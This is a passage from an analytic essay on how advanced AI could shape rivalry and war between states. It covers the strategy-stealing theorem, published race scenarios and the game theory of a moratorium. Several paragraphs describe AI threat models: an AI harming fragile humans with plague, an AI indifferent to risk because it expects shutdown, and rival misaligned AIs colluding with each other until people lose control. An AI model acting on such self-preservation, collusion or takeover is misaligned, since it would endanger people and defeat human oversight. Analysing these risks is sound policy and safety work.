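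Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* provides the mathematics behind this. Players compete for shares of a fixed total, under rules that treat them all alike. A coalition with three quarters of the players can split into three groups, each as large as the opposing side, and have each group independently copy the opponent's strategy. By symmetry, all four groups then expect the same share, so the opponent can't expect more than a quarter of the total.

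The theorem guarantees states less than it seems to. It counts only whole copies of the rival, so a side with 1.9 times its rival's resources can make only one copy and is guaranteed no more than half the total. The guarantee also covers only the larger side. In one of Taylor's games, everyone who picks the most popular option shares the whole prize, so a majority that secretly agrees on one option out of thousands leaves almost nothing for a rival with 49 per cent of the players.

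The larger side must also know its rival's strategy and be able to use it. Taylor points out that the right action depends on local facts such as a player's location. An island state can't copy a plan for a tank invasion, although it might copy the way of thinking that produced the plan.

### Where the argument breaks down in war

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption might fail, and three of them bear directly on war. One is that people are fragile, because they need air, food and medicine and an AI doesn't. An AI with no people to protect could spread a plague or destroy crops. Humans could in principle copy this strategy, but they would gain nothing by using it against the AI.

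This applies only partly to states, because both have populations to lose. It would matter more if one government cared much less about its people, had far better shelters or had already lost control to its AI. War also breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed total, because two states that fight over a region may destroy much of it and each end up with a fair share of what remains.

Recklessness can also give one side an advantage. Suppose one side threatens a move with a 10 per cent chance of destroying both countries unless it gets a disputed island. If the other government values survival at 100 and the island at 5, it loses 5 by giving way and an expected 10 by resisting. It could make the same threat in return, but it can't copy the first side's indifference to the result. An AI that expects its owners to shut it down might be this indifferent, and so might a ruler who expects to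 go to prison after a defeat.

The third is that AIs may find it easier to work together. Copies of one system can share plans and perhaps aims, while the people who own most of the world's resources disagree about how to use them. Among states, the closest equivalent is one government facing an alliance. An alliance with 60 per cent of the world's drones would outnumber a rival with the other 40 per cent. But if members holding a third of the alliance's drones stayed out of the war, the two sides would have the same number.

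Keeping people in the loop is a further handicap. Wei Dai's objection that an AI which defers to people inherits their mistakes also applies to states. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that an AI that answers to people may be unable to stop one that ignores the law, because its owners must obey the law and are liable if they don't. Armies have more legal freedom in war than companies have in peace, but the laws of war still forbid some methods.

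The model gives a rough estimate of this handicap. If *h* is a quarter, each human-directed drone counts for half an automated one under the square law, so a state with 60 per cent of the drones would fight as if it had about 43 per cent. The strategy-stealing argument might therefore still hold between states with equally good AI, but the resources of whichever side waits for approval would count for less.

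### What decides the published scenarios

Published accounts of rivalry between states with superintelligence end very differently, mostly because they make different assumptions about the effect of a lead in AI. Burdette and colleagues at RAND assume that human thinking limits neither side. This is close to assuming that both sides have equal AI, which makes numbers matter more. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", assumes instead that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

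*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which the group AI Scenarios published in December 2025, takes that assumption furthest. It holds that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines who wins. Once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. The race then ends when one state dominates all others, a state that has fallen behind starts a war to prevent this, or AI escapes human control.

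That conclusion depends on more than fast progress. If both states' AI doubles in capability every month, a state six months ahead stays 64 times as capable as its rival. The ratio grows only if better AI also shortens the doubling time and the rival can't steal that AI. According to the same scenario, no single factor decides the outcome if AI stops improving before it can automate its own research. Factories, allies and geography would then matter again.

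AI Scenarios (2025) notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI by withholding chips or equipment, but predicts that superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years. A smaller country may back a superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower has to win the race, avoid a great war and keep control of its AI. Even then, it could ignore the smaller country's wishes.

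A lead also has to last long enough for the attacker to develop a weapon from it. *The Polarity Problem* models competition between AI agents, but its three main quantities apply equally well to states: how long the attacker needs to develop an attack, how long the defender needs to develop a defence, and how far behind the defender is. In the simplest case, the defender is safe if its delay plus its development time is shorter than the attacker's development time. If an attack takes 12 months to develop and a defence takes 5, a defender that is 6 months behind will be ready one month before the attack is, while one that is 9 months behind will be ready two months after.

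The scenarios disagree most sharply about what would make a laggard attack. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the danger comes when progress is predictable or visible, because the laggard can see that it is about to lose. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that states have reason to strike early because nobody may recognise the decisive threshold until after a rival has crossed it.

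Both could be right, because some governments might need proof before attacking, while others might attack because they couldn't get it. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that accelerating development could make the rivalry more stable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear state would go to war over a research programme that appears harmless and that its leaders may dismiss as science fiction. But they add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

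Whether states should race to build advanced AI depends on how likely they are to lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control. They call the situation a trust dilemma (also known as a Stag Hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes four strategic worlds and finds that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under some conditions.

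Suppose, using invented scores, that a state gets 10 for winning the race, −10 for losing it and −100 if control of the AI is lost. If its rival has paused, the state gains by racing alone when the chance of losing control is below about 9 per cent. Above that, it does better to pause too. If its rival is racing, the state does better to race unless loss of control is certain, because in this example pausing doesn't make the rival's AI any safer. The argument for a moratorium therefore depends both on the danger being fairly large and on each state believing that the other has stopped.

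In the version of "AI 2027" where the race continues, the American and Chinese AIs reach a deal with each other that serves neither country, and people lose control. This outcome depends mainly on the assumption that misaligned systems on opposite sides can bargain with each other more easily than their governments can. The AI Futures Project later varied the number of competitors in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American companies are each only a month behind the leader. Because its rivals are so close, the leader's AI has much less time to turn its advantage into control, and it has more potential partners to bargain with.
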